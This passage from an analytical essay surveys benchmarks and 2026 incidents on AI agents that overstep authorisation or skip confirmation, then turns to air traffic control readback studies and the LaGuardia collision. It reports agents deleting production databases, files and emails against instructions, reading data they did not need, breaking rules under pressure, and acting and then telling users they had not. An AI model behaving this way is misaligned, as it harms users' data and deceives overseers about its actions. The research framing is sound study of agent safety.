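One weakness of the blast-radius result is that only the prompt's wording differed between the two levels. The simulated system stayed the same, so an agent that inspected it would have found the same files and services either way. Some agents may have trusted what they found over the prompt. Two later benchmarks varied the actual consequences, and both also found that this had little effect on agents' behavior.

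UnderSpecBench has other limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and larger ones may recognise ambiguity better. The researchers also switched off confirmation, so no approval prompt could stop a bad command. Prompts may not have stopped many, though, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 93% of them. The agents lacked the chat history and habits that a colleague would use to work out what "the old one" means. Each task has a single correct outcome, so the scoring may penalise a few defensible alternatives.

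### Pairs of tasks, one to do and one to leave

A benchmark in which asking is usually right can reward an agent that asks about everything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, in which both tasks share a simulated environment. One task is complete and consistent, and the agent should carry it out. In the other, a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools makes the action wrong, and the agent should decline or ask. The change might remove a required detail, make a tool fail or make two records contradict each other.

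An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both halves right. An agent that always acts passes every first half but fails every second half, so it scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that acts at random with probability q, without reading the task, passes both halves with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. To score higher, an agent has to tell the two halves apart.

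Liu and colleagues ran 17 models in four harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, while the average was 45.7%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should do but only 59.1% of the tasks they should leave alone. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the tasks it should leave alone. On the pairs built around an ambiguous action, the open-weight model GLM-5 scored highest at 53.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 33.3%.

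The models correctly declined 58.5% of the tasks that would have altered the environment and 61.8% of those that asked only for a report, so they were no more careful when an action would change something. This result adds separate support for the finding about blast radius, because the two kinds of task differ by more than the wording of a prompt.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back, it performed the action and then told the user that it had not gone ahead or could not. One task was to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. GPT-5.1 acted before declining in about 10% of the state-changing tasks it should have declined, and GPT-5.2 did so in about 9%. When the action is irreversible, this is worse than an honest mistake, because the user believes nothing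 has happened and doesn't look for a backup.

In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem only became apparent during the work, the agent carried on after its own tool lookup had already returned evidence of the problem.

Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a clarifying question as equally correct. That is reasonable for a test of restraint, but a question is more useful to the on-call engineer, because a one-word reply lets the agent continue, whereas a refusal leaves the service down and the engineer no better informed. A language model generated all the tasks and environments, though human annotators judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed.

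### Results on newer models

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, whether newer models were better at declining depended on the model family. Later Claude and Gemini models improved, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks and declined less reliably.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested a later set of models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, rebuilt them as simulated tasks, and produced 242 variations. Each task lists specific actions that the user did not authorise. In one, the user asks the agent to fix an error with the help of an online forum, and the forbidden action is to post there from the user's account. In every task, the agent is technically able to take the forbidden action but can finish without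 it.

Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Overall, it was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). Three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks, but completed runs were about as likely to include a forbidden action (19.1%) as runs overall.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. The agents took that action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when the action was harmful.

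In this benchmark, the agent could contact a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed. Asking was quick and reliable, so it was worthwhile even at very low values of p. Yet agents asked the user before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents that asked took a forbidden action in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference held up after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but it is still only a correlation, because some tasks may both invite questions and be easier to get right. Even if asking caused the whole difference, the 14.0% rate means that agents often asked about one thing and overstepped on another.

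The paper describes the 19.2% as one delegated task in five. That is true of its tasks, but the researchers built all of them from cases where an agent had already gone wrong, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. However, the scoring counts only the actions on each task's list, so it may miss other ways an agent overstepped. Forbidden actions also include acting on the right object without permission, not just acting on the wrong one.

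Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. The most capable of their 13 models went beyond what the task allowed in 43% to 61% of runs, although for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the job without doing so. Every task in their benchmark includes a tempting shortcut, and they kept a task only if two test models had taken such a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. They therefore call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how common the behaviour is. In most of the violations, the agent read data it didn't need, such as a manager's mailbox while drafting an email, which is a privacy problem but destroys nothing.

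Cao and colleagues found that more capable models overstep more, while Zhang and colleagues found no relation between completing tasks and overstepping. These results may be compatible, because the weakest models in the first study often did little and so had few chances to overstep. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest violation rate, at 3%, but completed only 27% of its tasks. Neither study suggests that capability alone makes agents stay within their instructions.

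### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied problems that users reported, whereas benchmarks measure mistakes that researchers thought of. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents, for descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user did not want. The search found 6,623 such descriptions.

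Two of their 23 categories are close to under-asking and over-asking. Under-escalation, which means taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without permission, made up 4.2% of the descriptions (276 cases). Over-escalation, which means asking for permission or input when the agent should have carried on, made up 1.2% (81 cases). Complaints about failing to ask were thus more than three times as common as complaints about asking too much.

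People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a needless question, so the Reddit complaints do not show that under-asking happens three times as often. The study has direct evidence that complaints are a poor guide to frequency. When 73 experienced users read examples of each failure and reported which ones they had encountered, their answers were unrelated to how often the failures came up on Reddit. The survey figures are also rough, since only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

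The same users' ratings of severity may be more useful, because the rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. They rated over-escalation among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, and under-escalation among those that were both serious and hard to notice. So the people who use agents most seem to accept the kind of trade the rule recommends, in which an agent asks some unnecessary questions to avoid a few destructive mistakes. But their ratings are not a safe guide to outages, because they were reading short scenarios at leisure, where a needless question takes a few seconds of attention and no service is down.

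### Four deletions in 2026

Incidents can show what the benchmarks leave out, such as whether the agent had a reason to hurry. The useful facts about each incident below are what was unclear, whether there was a deadline, and whether a readback would have exposed the error.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane gives a first-hand account of the April deletion. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, and Crane had not known that the token could delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old, and the next morning customers arrived at car-rental counters where the staff had no record of their bookings.

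The agent decided on its own to delete the volume, so the deletion did not result from an ambiguous instruction from Crane. He mentions no deadline, and the only urgency he describes came after the data was gone. A readback would probably have prevented the deletion, because "I am going to delete a volume to fix a login problem" would have surprised him whatever the volume was. A readback that called it "the staging volume", as the agent apparently believed it was, would have been less certain to work, since many developers regard staging data as disposable. Naming the service that was using the volume would have removed that doubt.

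In February, an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club's online course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file that lists what exists. He had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

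Grigorev then copied over the old file so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current file with the old one without Grigorev noticing. It soon said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one at a time. The command removes everything listed in the file, which now included the production system. It also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

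Here the agent did state its plan before acting, and Grigorev, who could have stopped it, let it go ahead. He writes that the plan looked logical, since Terraform had created the duplicates and could therefore remove them. The agent named the command but didn't say what it would delete. Grigorev would very likely have stopped it if he had seen a list of those objects that included the course database. He was moving a website to a new host late in the evening, and his account gives no reason he had to finish that night.

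Fortune (2026) identifies the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but destroying the production system also took the later swap of the files and a deletion command whose scope depended on them.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried the open-source agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, then connected it to her real one. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

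That instruction seems unambiguous, and tidying an inbox has no deadline. Yue had in effect ordered a confirmation, and the agent skipped it. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure came during "compaction", when an agent replaces a long history with a shorter summary to make room for more. The summary most likely dropped her condition. The small test inbox would have given little warning, because an agent with little to read does not need to compact its history. A list of the emails it was about to delete would have exposed the problem, but the agent did not follow her request for that list.

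In September a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer available, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes, so this case has the weakest evidence of the four. The fullest description is in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechRadar's coverage. The developer had told the agent to test some repairs on a copy of the project and leave the originals alone, but 614 folders in the copy were links to the originals. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the links and deleted the original files.

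The instruction was clear, the agent seems to have understood it, and the coverage mentions no deadline. A readback such as "I am about to delete the test copy" would have accurately described the plan, and the developer would have approved it. A file count would have been more revealing, since the agent removed roughly 55,550 files when only about 7,300 were meant to go. A warning that most of the files it was about to delete were outside the test folder would have been better still. In Guillemot's case, too, a harmless description didn't match what the command did.

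Newer models also make this kind of mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

These four incidents can't show how often asking would have been the mistake, because people publish accounts of agents that destroy something, but not of agents that prolong an outage by ten minutes while waiting for an answer. They do show that agents make these errors even without time pressure, since waiting would have done almost no harm in all four. If delay cost nothing in the stuck-node example, leaving only the $50 interruption, the break-even probability of error would fall to about 0.01%, or one in 9,000. No agent measured so far is nearly accurate enough to skip confirmation under those conditions.

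In these cases, r, the chance that a confirmation catches the error, is harder to estimate. A bare request for permission would clearly have been enough in only one of the four, the OpenClaw inbox. At DataTalks.Club the owner saw the plan and let it proceed, and the developer with the linked folders would have done the same. They needed to see facts about the system that the agent had either not looked up or not passed on, namely the names of the objects in the file, or the number and location of the files. An agent can supply those facts even when it is quite certain of its target, provided it takes them from the system and not from its own description of the plan.

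## What deadlines do to an agent's checking

A deadline increases the harm from waiting, the λd term in the rule, so an agent that follows the rule should confirm less often when time is short. Confirming less often is a mistake only if the agent skips a check that was worth the delay. We can't tell from the four deletions of 2026 whether agents make that mistake, because none of the accounts mentions a deadline.

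Urgent wording is not the same as a real time limit. An engineer can write "do it NOW" about a job that could wait until morning, and a disk can be ten minutes from full without anyone mentioning it. An agent that reacts only to wording will skip checks for anyone who writes urgently. It may also miss a real limit and still be waiting for confirmation when the disk fills.

### Urgent wording

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of urgent wording while holding everything else fixed. Their agents had to look up certain facts before taking a consequential action. For example, before refunding a charge, an agent had to establish that it was a duplicate and could be refunded. In 43 tasks, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent could not show that the action was justified. They then repeated the tasks with a general urgency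 cue, and separately with two other additions. The table gives the number of runs in which each model acted anyway.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Same, with urgent wording | 18 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 23 of 42 |
| Same, with a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
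| Same, with the requester claiming to have checked the record | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

Urgent wording did not make any of the three models act more often without the evidence. The decreases for DeepSeek and GLM may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals include or reach zero. The explicit warning had no clear effect either. Only the requester's claim made a large difference, and it made the agents more cautious, perhaps because they noticed that it conflicted with what the tools returned.

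The probe had so few tasks that it could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points in either direction. It also used one generic cue, which is milder than an engineer describing an outage. It measured whether agents acted without evidence, not whether they asked a person, so its results are more relevant to lookups than to confirmation.

Agents often skipped lookups even without time pressure. In the main benchmark, Lin and colleagues found that when agents acted in tasks that called for a single action, they did so before they had the required evidence 39% of the time for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Agents that gathered the evidence first went on to complete the task at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness. In the tasks with a missing record, querying the relevant tool did not always stop the agent from acting.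 The agent had queried it in 65 of the 66 runs where it acted, though it may not always have noticed that the record was missing.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) appears to show a much stronger effect of urgency. In each of its 365 tasks, a message or document falsely blames correct work for a problem. The agent can't get the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. In one urgent task, a firewall rule correctly blocks a range of addresses linked to attacks on customer accounts. A colleague says that the range belongs to a business partner that needs access immediately and that a deal is at risk, but doesn't say what to change.

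This is closer to confirmation because the right response includes asking a person a question. The study ran 14 models in Claude Code and measured harm by replaying later events, such as customer requests, against whatever the agent left behind. Mean harm is the average percentage of those events that failed.

| Type of pressure | Runs that damaged correct work | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 17% | 10.7 |
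| Urgency or emotion | 37% | 32.4 |
| Authority | 46% | 35.8 |
| Supposed evidence | 42% | 34.4 |
| Notes calling the agent error-prone | 38% | 27.8 |

Harm was three times as high under urgency as under neutral wording, but each task had only one type of pressure, so this comparison is between different tasks. Many of the neutral tasks may also have lacked an accuser. In the example Mao and colleagues give, the agent finds a doubt in its own notes while tidying up. Across the benchmark, mean harm was 8.5 in tasks without an accuser and 28.3 in tasks where somebody mildly questioned the work. Most of the gap between neutral and urgent tasks could therefore come from having an accuser at all rather than from time pressure.

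The probe by Lin and colleagues is the better evidence for the effect of urgent wording itself, because it changed only the wording. The false accusations still matter for an on-call agent, since real urgent messages often also contain a diagnosis. "The stuck node is taking the site down, wipe it" contains both a demand for speed and a claim about the cause, and the claim may do more damage.

A check in the harness can work regardless of how the message sounds. Mao and colleagues tested one that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Across two models and four harnesses, it cut the share of runs that damaged correct work from 42% to 12%. They did not report results for urgent tasks separately.

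### Obstacles and shrinking time

When an agent faces a deadline, its normal method has usually failed too, and the remaining options are worse. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) recreates this situation in 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, meaning an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. The agent has a task and two tools that can complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent is told that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in the agent's call.

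The agent then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. In the time-pressure version, the stated deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The stated loss from delay grows from under 5% of operations to over 95%, and demands for progress reports go from monthly to every second. The first messages are automated notices, and the last come from an executive or board member. Five other versions use pressures such as money, scarce resources or threats to replace the agent.

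Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models, all now old, under six kinds of pressure, including time pressure. On average, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure message and 46.9% by the end. Every kind of pressure raised the rate, but the models differed widely. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2% to 10.5%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.7% to 77.8%.

Part of the increase comes from giving the agents more chances. The first figure covers one round of up to twelve turns, while the second counts any use of the forbidden tool over as many as thirteen rounds. GPT-4o's rate rose from 4.7% to 46.1%, but a constant 4.7% chance in each round would produce about 46% without any effect from pressure. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives at most 39%, about half of the observed figure, so something made it more likely to use the tool as the rounds went on. That could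 be the messages, the repeated errors or both.

The deadline in these scenarios is also only stated in a message, and nothing happens in the simulation when the hour is up. The benchmark combines this stated deadline with a real obstacle, the broken safe tool, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, distinguish pressure that someone writes into a prompt from pressure that builds up as an agent works. The second kind appears when tools keep failing, the budget runs down or too few steps remain to complete every required check. In their first experiment, agents planned trips under constraints such as a budget. The researchers lengthened the tasks from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50, and in another version added random tool errors. Both changes made agents meet fewer of the constraints, and compliance fell more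 for the user's explicit requirements than for common-sense ones.

Nobody had told these agents to hurry, so the result shows that pressure from the work itself can reduce compliance. It is weak evidence about time pressure, however, because a longer task gives the agent more steps rather than fewer, and its instructions end up further back in a growing history. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails probably lost the condition she had set in a similar way.

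Jiang and Tang's main experiments gave agents goals that conflicted with rules in travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario. In one task, company policy forbids flights, but only a flight can get the user to their destination on time. Some tasks can't be completed without breaking the rule, so the agent should refuse. The researchers report that agents under this pressure gave up safety rules to finish the task. Stronger reasoning sped this up, because the models used it to justify breaking the rules.

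Both papers concern breaking rules, not confirming scope. The agent facing the no-flight policy knows what the policy forbids and which trip the user means. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, more than 99% of the answers were "no." The on-call agent, by contrast, doesn't know which node the engineer means. It can also follow a rule to confirm by accepting a delay, whereas some of the no-flight tasks could not be completed without breaking the rule.

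Suppose the company has told the agent always to confirm before wiping a node. The agent asks twice and gets no reply, while alerts keep arriving. Its approved method is failing, much as the safe tool did, and it could break the rule and wipe the node with one command. An agent that uses the forbidden tool after several errors might also wipe a node after several unanswered questions. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to test a confirmation rule with a person who doesn't answer, as well as with one who replies at once.

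### Knowing how much time is left

An agent needs to track elapsed time to respond to a time limit. A language model has no internal clock to check between steps, so it can get the time only from text, such as a timestamp added by the harness or the output of a command that prints the time. A limit on turns is easier to track because the agent can count them in the conversation.

In negotiation experiments from January 2026, agents adapted to a limit on the number of turns but adapted poorly to a limit in clock time. A repeated urgency cue worked better than a countdown, possibly because a countdown helps only if the agent can estimate how long its next steps will take, while it can act on "time is short" without that estimate.

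The finding may be compatible with the probe in which urgent wording changed little. The agents in that probe had no deadline, and the probe measured whether they acted without evidence. Urgency cues could make agents finish sooner without making them more willing to act when facts are missing. This is a guess, because neither experiment measured both effects.

An agent that loses track of time can make the wrong decision in the stuck-node example. Suppose the engineer takes four minutes to reply and the agent faces the earlier $300,000 deadline, when the healthy nodes' disks fill ten minutes into the outage. If one minute has passed, the answer will arrive before the disks fill, and the break-even probability of error is about 4.5%. After eight minutes, the answer will come too late, and the break-even probability is about 71%. With p at 50%, the agent should ask in the first case and act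 in the second, unless a holding action can protect the disks. If it believes only one minute has passed when eight have, it will ask and wait, even if the rest of its calculation is correct.

The harness can record when the incident started and the time of each question, so the model doesn't have to infer them from the conversation. The agent also needs to know how long the engineer will take to answer. Better timekeeping would not provide that, so the agent has to get it from records of past replies or from someone who knows the engineer is busy.

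### Time spent thinking

An agent's reasoning also takes time. In *Late but Valuable* (November 2026), the longest reasoning produced the largest gain but missed a 2.1-second deadline. Few decisions during outages must be made in two seconds, but the same tradeoff applies over minutes.

The same test applies to reasoning as to a lookup. In the stuck-node example, if the agent would otherwise wipe at once, a minute of reasoning helps only if it lowers the chance of a wrong target by more than one percentage point. Reasoning might do that by connecting facts the agent already has, such as an alert about one node and a log showing when the engineer opened that alert. If the context contains nothing about which node the engineer meant, more reasoning only adds delay.

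Extra lookups have the same weakness. In another test with missing records, Lin and colleagues added irrelevant material to the agents' evidence. The agents made about one more information request per task on average, but there was no clear change in how often they acted. In an outage, those requests would lengthen the delay without making the action safer.

It is also unclear whether more reasoning makes agents keep to their limits. Jiang and Tang found that more reasoning helped models justify violations, while Zhang and colleagues found almost the same rate of unauthorised actions at low and high reasoning effort. Neither result supports replacing a confirmation with longer reasoning. Reasoning also takes time, which is another reason to settle the rule before the emergency.

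### Confirming in a real emergency

None of these experiments measured how often an agent confirms its target when waiting does real harm. The probe by Lin and colleagues isolates urgent wording, but delay does no harm in it. The rule-breaking experiments add obstacles but leave little doubt about the target, and the negotiations test timekeeping without an irreversible command. A low rate of confirmation in any of them would not show whether the agent was right to skip the check, because none assigns a harm to waiting and compares it with the risk of a wrong target.

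A direct test could use the stuck node. The agent would face two equally plausible targets while a simulated service lost money every minute, and it could ask a person who replies after a known delay. Researchers would vary the delay, the loss per minute and the wording of the request separately. They would also have to rule out holding actions or score them as a separate choice.

Under the rule, an agent in such a test with p at 50% should ask if the reply takes an hour and the outage costs $500 a minute, but not if the outage costs $5,000 a minute. Urgent wording should make no difference once the agent knows the delay and the cost. An agent that stopped asking as soon as the engineer sounded stressed would be under-asking, and one that waited the full hour at $5,000 a minute would be over-asking.

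The agents in UnderSpecBench gave little weight to the blast radius, so agents may also ignore the harm caused by delay. If they do, they would confirm about as often in an emergency as when there is no hurry. They would then confirm too rarely when an answer comes quickly and too often when it comes late.

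## Readback in air traffic control

The stuck-node example assumes that the engineer catches 90% of wrong targets, but nobody measured that figure. Air traffic control has measured figures because pilots and controllers routinely use readback and their conversations are recorded. Researchers have used the recordings to count how often pilots repeat an instruction wrongly and how often the controller notices.

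### One exchange, step by step

A controller talks to many aircraft on one shared radio channel, so each instruction has to make clear which aircraft it is for as well as what to do. SKYbrary's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide* gives a typical exchange in the standard wording of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The controller says, "Big Jet 345, taxi to holding point C1, runway 27", and the pilot replies, "Taxi to holding point C1, runway 27, Big Jet 345". "Big Jet 345" is the call sign, the flight's name on the radio, and the holding point is where the aircraft must wait before it enters the runway.

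That reply is the readback. In the hearback, the controller compares it with the instruction. If the pilot had said "runway 29", the controller would have given the right number again and listened for a second readback. *Read-back or Hear-back* quotes the ICAO rule that the controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy immediately.

A readback can expose a mishearing, and according to a Nordian training text for European pilots, it also checks that the controller transmitted what they intended and that only the right aircraft will act.

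When a pilot reads an instruction back correctly, the controller often says nothing more. The pilot starts to comply without waiting for a reply, and the controller's silence counts as agreement. A readback used this way is weaker than a confirmation, in which the receiver waits for an answer before acting. It suits instructions that can still be corrected for a while, such as a turn, because a pilot on the wrong heading can turn back.

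### Which instructions pilots must read back

Pilots do not read back everything. Australia's regulator, CASA, publishes a list that closely follows ICAO's. Pilots there must read back:

- route clearances, amendments to them, and instructions to hold in flight
- the route and holding point in a taxi clearance
- any clearance or instruction to enter, cross, line up on, land on, take off from, taxi along or stay short of a runway
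- approach clearances
- the assigned runway, altimeter settings and radio frequencies
- transponder codes, which identify an aircraft on radar
- levels, headings, speeds and the direction of a turn

Weather reports and information about other traffic are not on the list, so "roger" is enough for those. CASA also tells pilots not to read back a runway that the controller has only told them to expect, which is sensible because the readback could sound like acceptance of an assigned runway.

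The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is less strict. Its handbook requires controllers to get an acknowledgement of every clearance or instruction, but the pilot may give it with a word such as "wilco" or "roger". According to AVweb's *Hear Back, Read Back*, by a working controller, the handbook also requires controllers to get a readback of any instruction to hold short of a runway and to make sure that anything a pilot reads back is correct.

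Nordian states the principle behind these lists: the more serious a misunderstanding could be, the stricter the readback requirement. Whether an instruction is on the lists therefore depends on the possible loss, L, regardless of how sure the pilot feels. A pilot who is certain of having heard "cross runway 4" must still read it back. The agents in UnderSpecBench did nearly the opposite, asking when they noticed a missing detail and almost completely ignoring the blast radius.

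ICAO's phraseology also guards against confusing the most dangerous instructions with others. Controllers say "take-off" only when they clear an aircraft to take off, and say "departure" at other times. They always issue the take-off clearance by itself, so pilots don't have to pick it out of a longer message.

### How often controllers catch an error

*An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) examined 48 hours of tape from ten US control towers, half from periods of high workload and half from periods of moderate workload. A former controller and two pilots reviewed the responses to 8,444 substantive messages, such as clearances to land. Pilots read back 28% of the messages in full and 37% in part. They answered another 27% with only an acknowledgement and 7% with a click of the microphone, neither of which would show the controller that a pilot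 had misheard the message.

The pilots made 19 readback errors, or about one in every 290 readbacks. Seven concerned taxi instructions, and five confused the left and right runways of the same number. Controllers missed seven of the 19, which gives an estimate of 63% for r, the chance that the check catches an error. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. Cardosi left out one uncorrected error, judging it a slip of the tongue because the pilot had offered to cross the runway the aircraft had just landed on. Counting it would lower r to 60%.

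Controllers caught 12 errors in roughly 5,500 readbacks, or about one in 460. If a readback takes three seconds, each catch used about 23 minutes of radio time. That time is well spent if the error could put two aircraft on one runway, but not if it concerns the weather.

In an earlier study that Cardosi cites, Morrow, Lee and Rodvold (1993) also found errors in fewer than 1% of readbacks in approach control, which handles aircraft arriving at and leaving busy airports. Controllers corrected only half of those errors.

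Both the error rate and the catch rate depend on what researchers count as an error. Cardosi separately counted 81 cases in which the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used. About half went uncorrected, but none caused a problem, since controllers could usually recognise the voice or see the aircraft. Adding these cases to the 19 errors would raise the error count about fivefold and lower r to about 51%. A stricter count that also included dropped words and rounded numbers would probably raise the error rate and lower the catch rate further, because controllers have little reason to correct a slip that misleads nobody. A study that reported many errors and a low catch rate could therefore reflect either a strict count or inattentive controllers.

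A controller who misses a readback error may still catch it later. In one of Cardosi's examples, a pilot cleared for take-off from runway 12 on a heading of 135 degrees read back a heading of 120. The controller missed the error but later corrected the aircraft's course. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) points out that studies of voice tapes leave out the controller's display, which shows whether an aircraft is following its instructions.

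The table shows the break-even probability, p*, for each of these catch rates and for an invented rate for a badly distracted engineer. The calculations use the stuck-node figures and a 2-minute reply.

| Source of r | Errors caught | p* |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 90% | 2.2% |
| Cardosi, towers | 63% | 3.2% |
| Morrow and colleagues, approach control | about 50% | about 4% |
| Invented case, distracted engineer | 10% | 20% |

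The choice among the first three rows matters little. Under any of them, an agent that faces two equally likely nodes should ask, and so should one with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the engineer caught only one error in ten, the agent with a 10% chance of being wrong should not ask yet. It should look for better evidence, or a better way to present the question, before it spends two minutes of an outage asking.

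All these values of r cover only errors that pilots read back aloud. In the towers Cardosi studied, pilots read back all or part of only 65% of messages. If they misheard the other messages just as often, controllers caught roughly 40% of all mishearings.

### Long messages and strong expectations

In some settings, pilots make more readback errors when instructions are longer. In Cardosi's earlier study of en route control, which handles aircraft between airports, messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but 26% of the readback errors. The tower tapes didn't show this pattern. Cardosi suggests that tower instructions are more predictable, so a pilot who knows the airport can easily remember a long one.

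Prinzo and colleagues analysed 50 hours of tape from five of the busiest US approach facilities, recorded during heavy workload between October 2003 and February 2004. Pilots made more readback errors and asked for more repeats when messages contained more information or covered more topics, such as heading, altitude and speed. They had the most trouble during the approach to landing. The paper attributes this to the limits of verbal memory, in which sounds begin to fade after about two seconds unless the listener rehearses them. It recommends that controllers send shorter, simpler messages, although this puts more messages on a crowded channel.

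Readback habits improved over the decade. Pilots in approach control gave a full readback about 60% of the time in a 1996 study by Cardosi, Brett and Han, and more than 82% of the time in Prinzo and colleagues' recordings.

Expectation can cause pilots to read back an instruction incorrectly and controllers to miss the error. In one of Cardosi's examples, a controller told a pilot to change runway and land on 16 left, but the pilot read back a clearance to land on 16 right, the runway the pilot had been expecting. Controllers tend to hear the readback they expect, and during busy periods their attention may already be on the next message. Cardosi concludes that it is unrealistic to expect controllers to catch every error while doing their other work.

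Cardosi therefore wants unsure pilots to ask instead of reading back a guess and hoping the controller will catch any mistake. Pilots on the tower tapes asked for a repeat 78 times, about four times as often as they made a readback error. An agent that has identified two candidate nodes is in the same position. Asking which one the engineer means is safer than reading back its best guess as if it were certain, because a distracted engineer may approve the guess.

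### The LaGuardia collision

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. The captain and first officer died, and 39 people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) reconstructs the radio exchange almost second by second.

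Two controllers were on duty. One was coordinating the response to an aircraft with an emergency near Terminal B. The other, the local controller, was handling the runways and had also taken over radio instructions to taxiing aircraft. At 23:35:07 the local controller cleared the jet to land on runway 4. Seven emergency vehicles heading for the terminal needed to cross that runway. The lead vehicle, Truck 7, called the tower at 23:35:47, but another transmission on the same frequency drowned it out. After a second attempt, its crew arranged for another fire truck, Truck 1, to call. At 23:36:44 the controller asked which vehicle needed to cross, and Truck 1 requested a crossing at taxiway D for "Truck 1 and company", meaning the whole convoy.

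| Time | Event | Jet | Truck 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:36:51 | Red warning lights come on at the crossing | 1.2 nautical miles from the crossing | Stopped, about 460 ft from the runway |
| 23:37:04 | Controller clears the convoy to cross | 4,400 ft away, 130 ft above ground | Still waiting |
| 23:37:07 | Truck 1 reads back the clearance | 3,700 ft away | Starts to move |
| 23:37:12 | First call to stop | 2,550 ft away, 30 ft above ground | About 400 ft from the runway, speeding up |
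| 23:37:17 | Jet's main wheels touch down | 1,450 ft away | Past the line where it should have held, at 24 mph |
| 23:37:20 | Second call to stop | Braking | Just over 100 ft from the runway, at 29 mph |
| 23:37:22 | Truck 1 enters the runway | 400 ft away | 30 mph |
| 23:37:24 | Collision | 104 mph at last recording | Turning left |

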